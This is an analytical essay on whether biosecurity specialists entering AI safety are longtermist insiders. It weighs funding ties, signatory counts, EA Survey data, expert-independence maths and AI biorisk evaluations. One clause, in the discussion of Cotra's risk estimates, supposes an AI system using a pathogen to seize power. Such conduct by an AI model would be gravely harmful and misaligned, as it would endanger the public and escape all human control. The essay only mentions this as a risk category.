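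This money comes from OpenAI, which sells AI, and not from a longtermist donor, so it doesn't make NTI's staff insiders or funded specialists. But it matters to anyone who values outside experts for their independence. SecureBio's AI team grew partly because AI companies wanted its tests, and NTI now takes money from one. A specialist could be entirely new to longtermism and still depend on the industry whose risks she assesses. The sums are so small that it would be unfair to suppose OpenAI has bought NTI's opinion. A larger grant, or one that NTI couldn't easily replace, would be a better reason to worry.

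### Counting the signatories

Signatures are another way to look for a network, because readers can match the names on a public list with employers and their donors. The best list for this is the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025), which Cassidy Nelson, Piers Millett and Jonas Sandbrink signed. It had 40 signatories in July 2025, including virologists, officials, AI researchers and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand.

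The count below classifies the researchers' employers, not their beliefs. An employer meets the strict test if it was founded with longtermist money, so the test comes close to identifying longtermist institutions. The loose test requires only a published Open Philanthropy grant, so it also includes conventional institutions that took the money.

Eight of the 40 pass the loose test:

- Severance and Yassif, at NTI
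- Tom Inglesby, at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security
- Beth Cameron, at Brown University's Pandemic Center
- Esvelt, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose Media Lab had a grant of $264,000
- Nelson, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- Jacob Swett, at Blueprint Biosecurity
- Dan Hendrycks, at the Center for AI Safety

Counting a grant to any part of a signatory's university would raise the total to 11, adding George Church at Harvard and David Relman and Le Cong at Stanford. This rule is generous, because a professor of medicine may have no contact with the computer scientist at the same university who received the grant.

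The results are very different under the strict test. NTI and the three universities fail it because they existed long before Open Philanthropy, which rules out Severance, Yassif, Inglesby, Cameron and Esvelt. The founding donors are unconfirmed for the other three employers and for five more organisations on the list that might pass: LawZero (Yoshua Bengio), the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (Millett), Sentinel Bio (Claire Qureshi), SaferAI (Siméon Campos) and Concordia AI (Brian Tse). If all eight started with longtermist money, eight signatories would pass the strict test. The five signatories from the additional organisations would then also pass the loose test, provided it counted grants from any longtermist donor.

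| Test applied to the employer | Confirmed | If all eight unconfirmed employers qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist money founded it | 0 of 40 (0%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| It has a published grant | 8 of 40 (20%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Any part of the same university has one | 11 of 40 (28%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The share with a longtermist connection therefore ranges from zero to 40% for the same people and the same statement. A critic who wanted to show that the statement's writers and audience belonged to one network could cite 40%, and a defender could cite the confirmed figure for founding money, which is zero. Most of the range comes from the choice of test, although more research on founding donors would narrow it.

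Anthropic is hard to classify. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife is Open Philanthropy's main donor, was a major investor in the company's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. If an investment counts as founding money, Anjali Gopal, who signed as an Anthropic employee, passes the strict test and every figure in the table goes up by one. It seems better to leave her out, since an investor expects a share in the company and a grant-maker doesn't. But before she signed, Gopal co-wrote the paper on SecureBio's experiment with open models. Her move from biosecurity to an AI developer is far more relevant than Moskovitz's investment, and a count of current employers doesn't show it.

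Changing the list makes much less difference. NTI later added three names, Sigrid Bratlie, Santanu Dasgupta and Yi Zeng, which lowers the loose share from 20% to 19% unless one of their employers also has a grant. Leaving out Clark and six signatories who come from AI, including Hendrycks and Bengio, raises it to 21%. Geography matters more, because all eight people who pass the loose test work at American or British institutions, while other signatories are based in countries such as Nigeria, India, China, South Korea and Singapore. If we counted only signatories at American and British institutions, the share with funded employers would be higher.

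Cameron meets the loose test because two of her employers have taken longtermist money, which has little to do with membership. When Open Philanthropy explained its $6 million grant to NTI, where she then worked, it noted that she had been senior director for global health security and biodefence on the White House National Security Council staff. She later signed the statement while at Brown, whose Pandemic Center received $450,000. Her government career came first, so if she took up AI work, "funded specialist" would describe her better than "insider".

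Career histories also identify different people than the employer tests do. At least four signatories, 10% of the list, held posts at longtermist institutions: Nelson, Millett and Sandbrink at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Yassif at Open Philanthropy. The loose test includes Nelson and Yassif but misses Millett, whose current employer has no confirmed grant, and Sandbrink, who signed in a personal capacity and gave no employer. Sandbrink had received $77,000 from Open Philanthropy by 1a3orn's count, so he has a clearer financial connection than Cameron or Inglesby.

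The count also changes as people change jobs. Steph Guerra signed in 2025 as a former White House official, so she had no funded employer. By August 2026 she was at RAND and would be counted under the same test.

The list is also a poor sample of the biosecurity field. NTI's forum produced the statement and invited further signatures by email, so people who already knew NTI were more likely to hear of it. A specialist who thought the danger exaggerated had no reason to sign. If sceptics are more common among people with no longtermist connection, the list will contain too few outsiders, whichever test identifies them.

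## Surveys and first-person statements: how many moved, and in which direction

A survey should give a better count than a list of signatories, which misses anyone the organisers didn't reach. The closest thing to such a survey is the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism. A biosecurity worker, crediting a talk by 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, cited its figures in a forum comment: 18% of engaged effective altruists worked on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity. The commenter compared these figures with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of extinction risk over the next century, about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Because AI had four and a half times as many people but only three times the risk, the commenter wanted more people to move into biosecurity.

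### Where the 18% and the 4% come from

Todd (2021) published the figures in August 2021 in *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, but he made the estimates in early 2020 from the 2019 survey, according to the copy of the post on the website of his organisation, 80,000 Hours. They describe the community before Covid and about three years before ChatGPT. The survey team didn't repeat the question in 2020.

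Todd used only the respondents who rated their own engagement 5, the top score, though those who rated themselves 4 had answered very similarly. His category covered AI in general, not just alignment. Respondents could name several areas they worked on, and he scaled the answers to add up to 100%, so the 4% is a share of answers, not of people. Someone who worked on both AI and biosecurity appears under both. This is a problem here because a person who already worked on both in 2019 was hardly new to AI in 2023.

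He also used the shares to estimate that about 430 people were working on AI and 96 on biosecurity. In October 2021 he added that he had matched the community's total to the wrong level of engagement, so the headcounts are doubtful, though the ratio between them doesn't change.

### How large a share the movers could be

Suppose that nobody else joined or left either field after 2019. If half of the biosecurity members had moved to AI, those who moved would make up 2 of every 20 AI workers in the community, or 10%. If all of them had moved, they would make up 4 of 22, or 18%, and the other 82% would have come from somewhere else.

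This limit applies only to the people who were in place in 2019. Different assumptions about growth raise or lower it substantially.

| Assumption | Movers among AI workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the biosecurity members moved | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| All of them moved | 4 of 22 | 18% |
| All moved, and other recruits had doubled the AI workforce | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| All moved, after biosecurity had doubled and AI had not grown | 8 of 26 | 31% |
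| All moved, and as many AI workers were outside the community as inside it | 4 of 44 | 9% |

The 31% is the least plausible result, because the number of people working on AI safety certainly grew. Covid may well have drawn more effective altruists into biosecurity before 2023, but the share would have risen above 18% only if biosecurity had grown faster than AI. The assumption behind the 9% is only an illustration, since the survey can't measure how many AI workers have no connection with effective altruism.

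The calculation also leaves out biosecurity specialists who were never part of the community, which is a more serious gap. If a hundred virologists with no interest in effective altruism had joined AI companies in 2024, none of these figures would change. The limit therefore applies mostly to insiders and is almost no use for estimating the number of outside newcomers.

Todd's funding estimates suggest that the survey could have missed many specialists. In 2019 the community's donors gave about $41 million to biosecurity and $40 million to AI, but biosecurity had more than four times as much money for each committed member working on it. Part of the difference may be that laboratory work costs more than desk research, but a gap would also arise if much of the money paid people outside the community, as the grants to Johns Hopkins and NTI probably did. In the comments on *How are resources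 in EA allocated across issues*, a reader who knew the animal welfare charities guessed that under 10% of staff at many of the bigger ones engaged with effective altruism beyond their own subject, and that far fewer filled in the survey. If biosecurity is similar, a survey of effective altruists would miss most funded specialists.

### How far to trust the survey

Rethink Priorities, the survey's later organiser, acknowledges in *Demographics* that many people don't respond, that response rates probably vary between groups, and that the population is hard to find and keeps changing. Nobody has a complete list of effective altruists to check the sample against, so the team can't simply reweight the answers as a pollster would with census figures.

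Survey results can also depend heavily on who answers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports responses from about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. They tended to find AI and existential risk less promising than global health and animal welfare. A member of the EA Survey team objected that the team's own data showed the opposite. AI and biosecurity were the two highest priorities among more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations, and among more than 800 who did direct work. Both results could be right, because the teams asked different questions, one about which causes were promising and the other about which deserved resources. Still, if two surveys of active members can disagree about the community's main priorities, a share as small as 4% needs a wide margin of error.

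### What the newest survey measures

The 2024 survey can't be used to update Todd's shares because respondents were asked which causes should get resources, not what they work on. Pedersen and Moss analyse about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. About 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and 62% said the same of biosecurity. AI's ratings had risen since the previous survey, in 2022, and biosecurity's had fallen. These changes fit a shift of interest towards AI, but people may not have changed what they work on.

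Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who agreed that effects on the very long-term future matter most tended to give AI a higher priority. They found no strong relationship between that view and the priority given to biosecurity. This result is more useful for judging whether biosecurity people share the assumptions of AI safety.

An earlier survey has a similar pattern. It asked respondents to choose one broad area, such as global poverty, animal welfare or the long-term future, which included catastrophic risks. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 85% of those whose top priority was AI chose the long-term future, compared with 55% of those whose top priority was biosecurity. So even inside effective altruism, a preference for biosecurity is a weaker sign of longtermism than a preference for AI. Respondents weren't necessarily working in either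 field, but the difference is a reason not to treat every effective altruist in biosecurity as a longtermist.

### Surveys that asked about changes

Rethink Charity also asked whether people had changed their main cause since they joined. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% had. Most of the switchers (57%) had started with global poverty, and the next most common starting cause was climate change (11%). More than half now favoured the long-term future.

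Changing cause is therefore common in this community, and Rethink Charity found it more common among the highly engaged. But the published results can't show how many people went from biosecurity to AI. Too few respondents had started with the smaller causes, so the analysts grouped many of these causes as "all other causes". The broad categories don't reveal the move either, because someone who made it could have chosen the long-term future both times.

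One study, Hurford and Barnett's *Have EA priorities changed over time* (2017), did follow the same people. It matched 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. For each cause, it subtracted the number who had stopped seeing it as a top or near-top priority from the number who had started to. AI gained 36 people and lost 7, a net gain of 29. Far-future concerns other than AI had a net gain of 14, while poverty lost 8 and politics lost 13.

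AI and the other long-term causes both gained supporters in those two years. People could rate several causes highly, so one cause could gain support without another losing it. Hurford and Barnett measured opinions rather than jobs and give no separate figure for biosecurity. Their data also end long before the moves that began around 2023. No published survey appears to have followed people from biosecurity work into AI work, or back.

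### What people in the field have said

Without such a survey, the best evidence on direction is what people in the field have noticed. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) summarises more than 25 private conversations that Todd held in early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers working on catastrophic risks. Todd reports that the number of people in AI safety had risen sharply, partly because existing organisations had shifted their effort and partly because new people had arrived after the subject became prominent. He gives the example of Rethink Priorities, an existing research organisation that had started an AI policy think tank.

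Replying to a reader who wanted less about AI, Todd estimated that AI now took up at least 60% of the community's resources for catastrophic risk. He added that even people working on biological risk were "pretty focused on the AI/Bio intersection". If he is right, many of them took up AI while staying in biosecurity, and a survey question with separate boxes for the two fields might miss the change. He acknowledged that his own special interest in AI biased his impression, and thought it would be ideal to hear from more people in biosecurity.

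In 2025 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, encouraged the opposite move, urging generalists in AI safety and policy to consider switching to biosecurity. She meant people good at operations, analysis, writing or getting things done. She still thought AI was much more dangerous, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. But she thought biosecurity was more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work, such as detecting pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. She said that biosecurity wasn't her subject and that she had largely taken the estimate of its risk from a colleague.

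Her two percentages also cover some of the same risks. She guessed that the biological figure included the risk from people using AI to make worse weapons, but not from an AI system using a pathogen to take power. A generalist who took her advice might therefore leave an AI organisation and still work on a danger that AI had made worse.

A commenter on the same forum suspected that too many people had already moved from other catastrophic risks into AI alignment, leaving too few in biosecurity. The commenter thought they moved because AI work had higher status and was better for a career. Someone replied that biosecurity offered few ways in, partly because its researchers feared that discussing the worst cases in public would help attackers, and that the argument that AI could cause extinction was more convincing. The first commenter accepted much of this but thought that money, social influence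 and the excitement of a fast-moving technology probably mattered more, and admitted that this was true of their own choices.

That admission is the only part of the exchange in which someone describes their own motives; the rest is opinion about other people. Cotra's appeal is even weaker evidence that anyone moved. It shows that she thought the switch was practical for people already working on AI and that too few of them were making it.

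### One labour market, or two fields that need generalists

Cotra and the commenter both thought that the same people could do useful work in either field, and the commenter said that the entrepreneurs biosecurity most needed did not have to have a background in biology. That sounds like one labour market, in which people go wherever they think the need is greatest. If biosecurity specialists had arrived in AI safety as a separate profession, most of the movement should have been in one direction, and returning to biosecurity should have required a biologist's training.

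A simpler explanation is that both fields need generalists. An accountant who leaves a hospital for a bank proves nothing about doctors. Cotra explicitly addressed generalists, so her post can't show that virologists and machine-learning researchers belong to one profession.

The 2019 survey gives this explanation some support. In its report on careers, Rethink Charity found that 27% of the 1,206 people who listed their experience had at least three years in software engineering, and 18% had at least three years in management. Only 13 people, about 1%, had three years in technical AI safety. Leaders of effective altruist organisations put generalist researchers, operations staff and managers first among what their own organisations would need. These organisations also had no shortage of candidates. About 600 respondents had applied to such organisations or planned to work at one but had not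 yet done so, twice as many as had ever worked at one.

But these generalists had answered a survey of effective altruists, and many were looking for jobs within the movement, so they were not a random sample of office workers. They also had access to the same careers advice. 80,000 Hours tells most of its readers to consider AI, then recommends biosecurity partly because it "doesn't require working on AI". One reader of Todd's 2021 post argued that in global health a huge workforce outside effective altruism already pursues the same goals, whereas in AI risk and biosecurity most outsiders disagree with effective altruists about what to focus on. An employer in AI risk or biosecurity who believed that might choose a committed generalist over an expert with other priorities.

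For generalists, the two explanations are largely the same, because both fields recruit them from one community. Someone who managed a biosecurity project for three years before joining an AI organisation has probably changed subject without leaving that community. For scientists, there is much less evidence of two-way movement. Moulange and Nevo moved roughly from machine learning into biosecurity, and Mak and Götting moved from virology to AI, but four careers are too few to show that their professions have merged.

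## Theory and argument: did their arrival make the field more diverse?

A virologist such as Mak or Götting adds a discipline to a team of programmers. But organisations that call their work on AI and biology diverse often mean that it includes people from different countries and occupations. NTI, for example, describes its AIxBio Global Forum as international and as a mix of policy makers, AI developers, bioscience researchers and people from "biosecurity and AI safety communities". That description would still be true if one donor paid every member and they all held the same opinions.

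The roundtable on AI and biology that the Federation of American Scientists held in June 2025 drew over 50 people from a range of disciplines in universities, companies and government, including staff from two congressional offices. But the Future of Life Institute paid for the event, and one of its employees wrote the first of the three papers participants were given to read in advance, which was about how to frame the risks. The federation's own staff wrote the other two. People from very different jobs may therefore have arrived with the same outline in mind, though they still disagreed. Some worried most about chatbots that help novices and others about design tools in skilled hands, while a few cautioned that poor data and the need for laboratory know-how still limit both.

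A bolder claim is that the people concerned think differently from one another, which is much harder to check than where they work. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised existential risk research as too homogeneous. According to Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), some people who saw drafts replied that the community was "already very cognitively diverse". This is her account of private remarks, which predate most of the moves from biosecurity into AI.

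### Why independence matters

Averaging several experts' estimates helps because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. It helps much less if the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose *n* experts estimate how likely AI is to help someone cause a pandemic. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. For *m* fully independent experts it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

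*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten experts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (10 / 5.5). An eleventh from the same group adds less than 0.02, and even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than two.

If the ten are instead five AI safety researchers and five biosecurity specialists, and the correlation within each group stays at 0.5, the result depends on how strongly errors correlate between the groups.

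| Correlation between the two groups | Effective number of independent judgements |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no different from colleagues) | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 0 (fully independent) | 3.3 |

These correlations are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured them for either profession. Critics who call biosecurity insiders redundant implicitly place them in the top row, while treating them as complete newcomers places them in the bottom row.

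The weight given to an outsider also matters. If one fully independent expert joins the original ten and all eleven estimates count equally, the total rises from 1.8 to 2.2. If the group treats its ten members' average as a single estimate and weighs it against hers in the ratio 1.8 to 1, the total rises to 2.8. An organisation that hires an outsider and gives her one vote in eleven therefore loses about two-thirds of what she could add.

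She also doesn't need to be as accurate as the others. If her errors had four times the variance of theirs, then with the right weighting she would count as a quarter of an expert, which is still far more than the eleventh insider adds. But if all eleven put the risk ten times too high, their average will also be ten times too high, because averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares.

The correlation between researchers' errors can also vary by question. A virologist who spent years at FHI might share her colleagues' errors about the chance of human extinction but not those about growing a virus. A single figure for her independence would hide this difference.

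### Hong and Page's argument, and Thompson's objection

Cremer and Kemp rely on a more ambitious argument for diversity, which Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a ring, each with a random height. Each problem solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checked the points at those distances ahead, moved whenever one was higher, and stopped when none was.

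Hong and Page ranked the rules by how well each did alone, then compared teams of the best rules with teams chosen at random. When one member got stuck, the next took over from the same point. The random teams did better on average, because the best rules were similar and tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals.

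The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions guarantee its result. One assumption is that wherever the search gets stuck, someone in the pool can improve on that point, so a large enough random group will contain everyone it needs to reach the top. Another is that no individual always reaches the top alone. Since the pool contains many copies of each individual, the group of "best" performers ends up as copies of one person, who sometimes fails, and the random group beats it because it always succeeds. Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as stated, and that adding the assumption needed to repair it made the result nearly trivial.

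Cremer and Kemp write that "accuracy gains from diversity trump gains from improving individual accuracy", without giving the conditions. Neither the simulation nor the theorem can support a claim that strong. The formula for correlated errors is a safer basis for their argument. Under that formula, independence is valuable, but a sufficiently accurate insider can be worth more than a poorly informed outsider.

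Hong and Page's simulation also fits some biosecurity work better than the rest. It assumes that all the problem solvers can see how high a point is and that they all want the highest. A team trying to find out why a laboratory protocol failed is in roughly that position, because someone can run the corrected protocol and everyone can see whether it works. A virologist who tries a step that no programmer would have thought of is useful there, whoever funds her. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk by 2100 this way, and people who disagree about what to protect don't share the single goal that the simulation assumes.

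### What critics say about the field's composition

Cremer worked at FHI when she and Kemp wrote their paper, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were insiders criticising their own field. Their main target was what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians think people should maximise total wellbeing, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming something more than human, and strong longtermists often put effects on the far future first. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but think it is dangerous for a whole field to depend on one.

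Cremer and Kemp describe the field as homogeneous, to varying degrees, in class, ideology, gender, nationality and professional background, and "at the highest levels dominated by analytic moral philosophers". FHI's biosecurity researchers clearly added diversity of professional background, since they came from medicine, zoology and arms control, but they may have added little ideological diversity. Cremer and Kemp cite Millett and Snyder-Beattie's well-known 2017 biosecurity paper among their examples of the field's usual method, expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. They think this method is least reliable when the probabilities are tiny and uncertain.

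More biosecurity hires wouldn't satisfy Cremer and Kemp. They want citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking, a choice that a hospital virologist has no more right than a philosopher to make for everyone else. They also want to separate the scientific study of catastrophes from the ethics of the far future.

Some commenters on Cremer's post thought the paper covered too much. One complained that it often asserted its case against the techno-utopian approach rather than arguing it, and that it ignored the difficulty of representing future generations in a democracy. But others in the field accepted the general point about the field's composition. In May 2023 researchers at a workshop run by FHI and the Cambridge centre drew up a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, acknowledging that the field still lacked the variety of methods and perspectives it needed.

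Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, were more concerned with AI safety's methods. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Some biosecurity specialists already work this way, for example by studying how DNA suppliers, which would have to stop an attack, check their customers. Specialists who only write virology questions for a model are adding to the technical agenda.

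Others think a wider definition of AI safety would make the term useless. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called it "totally absurd" to put threats to civilisation together with complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures. His objection hardly applies to biosecurity, since an engineered pandemic could threaten civilisation. This probably made biosecurity specialists easier for the AI safety field to accept than critics of biased images, so the specialists' acceptance is limited evidence of the field's openness.

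### Shared premises and a shared funder

One reason to think insiders add little is that institutions looked for people who already shared their concerns. FHI wanted biosecurity applicants who shared its interest in threats to civilisation, and Open Philanthropy hoped to build a field of people who cared about the same risks. If an institution selects people because they accept a premise, hiring from more professions doesn't give it independent judgements on that premise.

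Informal hiring makes this worse. Alex Altair, an independent AI researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than a stranger, whom he would have to check. That is sensible for one vacancy, but if every employer does it, a biosecurity specialist who has met AI researchers at effective altruism conferences has an advantage over an equally good one who hasn't.

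Insiders may also be hard to recognise once they have spread out. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues argue that members of the AI safety community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in the wider debate. An official who consults a think tank, a university and an AI company might think she has three separate opinions, but the formula would give fewer than three if all the advisers learned the subject at one institute.

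Dependence on one funder could also hide disagreement. Cremer says senior scholars told her privately that criticising leading figures might cost them funding. She didn't know whether they were right, and several grant-makers replied that it wouldn't. One wrote that whoever had made such predictions "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These assurances are some evidence that critics would keep their funding, but a researcher who fears losing a grant may keep quiet even if her funder would welcome criticism.

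This argument is strongest for people like Snyder-Beattie, who took up biosecurity at FHI itself. It is weaker for Millett, whose ideas about weapons treaties were probably well formed before he arrived. It is much more convincing for views on how to rank the world's problems than for views on whether a laboratory method works.

### What specialists know, whatever their affiliation

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Götting explains that this shocked his team because the test was supposed to measure tacit knowledge, the unspoken skill scientists pick up through practice. He came to suspect that people call this knowledge tacit partly because they can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A programmer could have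 recorded the same score, but would have had little reason to be surprised by it or to revise a theory of how scientists learn.

Specialists also give advice that AI researchers might not. David Manheim, who once worked with Gregory Lewis on a dataset of laboratory accidents, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of useful measures against biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agreed, and added that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, so it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge stops people. Both have ties to the longtermist world, Manheim through his work with Lewis and Batalis through an employer that Open Philanthropy once funded almost entirely. If those ties determined their advice, one would not expect both to direct attention away from AI.

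Biosecurity specialists might also bring different habits. Cremer and Kemp observed in 2021 that existential risk researchers often favoured stopping dangerous biological research but rarely proposed stopping AI. Someone used to asking whether an experiment should happen at all could ask the same about training an AI model. But Cremer and Kemp suspected that the field treated the two differently because it wanted advanced AI for its vision of the future and had no such use for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. If so, the same researcher might be cautious about those experiments but not about AI. No published comparison appears to show whether the specialists who moved into AI support moratoriums more often than their new colleagues.

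Their knowledge also has to reach the people who need it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that AI safety papers on biological risk and established work on managing that risk rarely cite each other. Nelson and Sandbrink had published on AI and biology by then, so a few specialists were evidently not enough to connect the two literatures.

### Agreement that comes from evidence

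"Insider" can be an unfair label if it implies that someone agrees with her colleagues because they are her colleagues. People can also agree because they have seen the same evidence, as when ten doctors look at an X-ray and agree that a leg is broken. Nelson says longtermist arguments persuaded her to change career, and she joined FHI afterwards, so it would be wrong to infer that the institute gave her the view.

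Someone can also reach FHI's priorities without accepting the whole techno-utopian approach. Suppose a doctor expects 8 billion people to be alive at any time for the next 10,000 years, each living for 80 years, which makes about a trillion people. If she gives each of them only 2% of the weight of someone alive now, they count for as much as 20 billion living people, two and a half times the present population. She could reject transhumanism and most of longtermism and still think that preventing extinction deserves special attention. She would also have to judge from the evidence that the risk was large enough to matter.

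The evidence on AI and biology is mixed, and both sides have had to take account of it. The virology test was evidence against the view that tacit knowledge would protect the world. A later study by the non-profit Active Site, which Transformer also describes, was evidence for it. In that study, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks, some of them using AI and the others only the internet. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and AI made no significant difference. The study used models from mid-2025, so it can't settle whether newer ones would help.

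Dates help show whether researchers came to agree before or after there was evidence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had made AI a main subject by 2011, long before anyone could test whether a language model helped a novice in a laboratory. A biosecurity researcher who picked up a general worry about AI there was persuaded by arguments, but her opinion about chatbots and pathogens could have come from later experiments. Asking about the two separately would give a clearer picture of how independent her views are.

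Even so, people who each reason honestly can make the same mistake. If the X-ray belongs to another patient, all ten doctors will be wrong. Similarly, if an institute mostly attracts people persuaded by a particular argument, and that argument is flawed, its staff will tend to share the error, however carefully each of them thought about it. The objection to the label is therefore a good defence of the researchers' integrity, but it is little help to someone who wants a second opinion.

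### A sceptical paper from elsewhere

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* is a useful comparison because none of its 13 authors lists a biosecurity organisation as an employer. Seven work at universities and two at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI. Three work at Cohere or its research arm and one at Mistral, both companies that build AI models.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models and biological design tools of 2024 posed no immediate risk, and that studies of the danger were often speculative or used weak methods. They wanted researchers to examine every step from intention to attack, because a chatbot that helps with planning doesn't supply a laboratory or the skill to use one. They also cautioned that dismissing possible future harm would be irresponsible. Their conclusions are less alarming than those of early SecureBio papers, and quite close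 to the view of the specialists who told Transformer that they worried more about skilled attackers than novices.

The authors have interests of their own. Cohere and Mistral sell general-purpose models, and the paper recommended concentrating on models built or adapted for biology rather than on all general-purpose ones. That may well be good advice, and most of the authors don't work for either company. But a critic who distrusts a biosecurity paper because of its funder should be equally careful about a sceptical one with four authors from AI developers. The affiliations also don't show who has funded the other nine authors.

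The paper depends partly on biosecurity insiders. Its account of the steps to an attack comes from Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 study, written at FHI. Peppin and colleagues thank Richard Moulange and Markus Anderljung for comments, and their sources on the practical obstacles include a 2013 report on myths about amateur biology that Piers Millett co-wrote. Outsiders could check the insiders' claims partly because insiders had published useful work, which is a point in favour of the specialists' knowledge.

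Peppin and colleagues also found a possible source of shared error unrelated to longtermism. Their review lists four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack, and Gryphon Scientific took part in three: RAND's study, OpenAI's test with 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and Anthropic's test of Claude 3. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant effect, while Anthropic reported minor "uplift", meaning extra help from the model, without giving full details. These three results may not be independent. If Gryphon repeated a mistake in designing or scoring the tests, the two reassuring results might both be wrong for the same reason.

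### Sex, nationality and region

There appear to be no published figures on the sex or nationality of the biosecurity specialists who moved into AI work. Cremer and Kemp say that existential risk research is homogeneous in gender and nationality, among other ways, but they give no head count for the field. Their closest figure comes from a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of 760 respondents were men. That survey is old and covers a different group, so it can't serve as a baseline.

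At least eight of the 19 people on NTI's list of forum members, or 42%, work at institutions based in Singapore, Jordan, India, Nigeria or China. But the forum has more than 25 members and not all of them chose to be listed, so the share for the whole forum could be below a third or above a half. An employer's address also doesn't establish nationality. The list doesn't show the sex of most people on it, because 13 of the 19 appear with academic or military titles instead of Mr or Ms.

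There is weaker available evidence that the specialists who took jobs in AI safety made the field more regionally diverse. Cremer and Kemp placed most of the existential-risk field in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Transformer describes AI safety as concentrated in London and the Bay Area. The six FHI researchers had all worked in Oxford, and Nelson's later employer is in London. NTI and RAND's policy staff add experience of Washington, but that is hardly a new region for the field, since its main funders and AI companies are already American.
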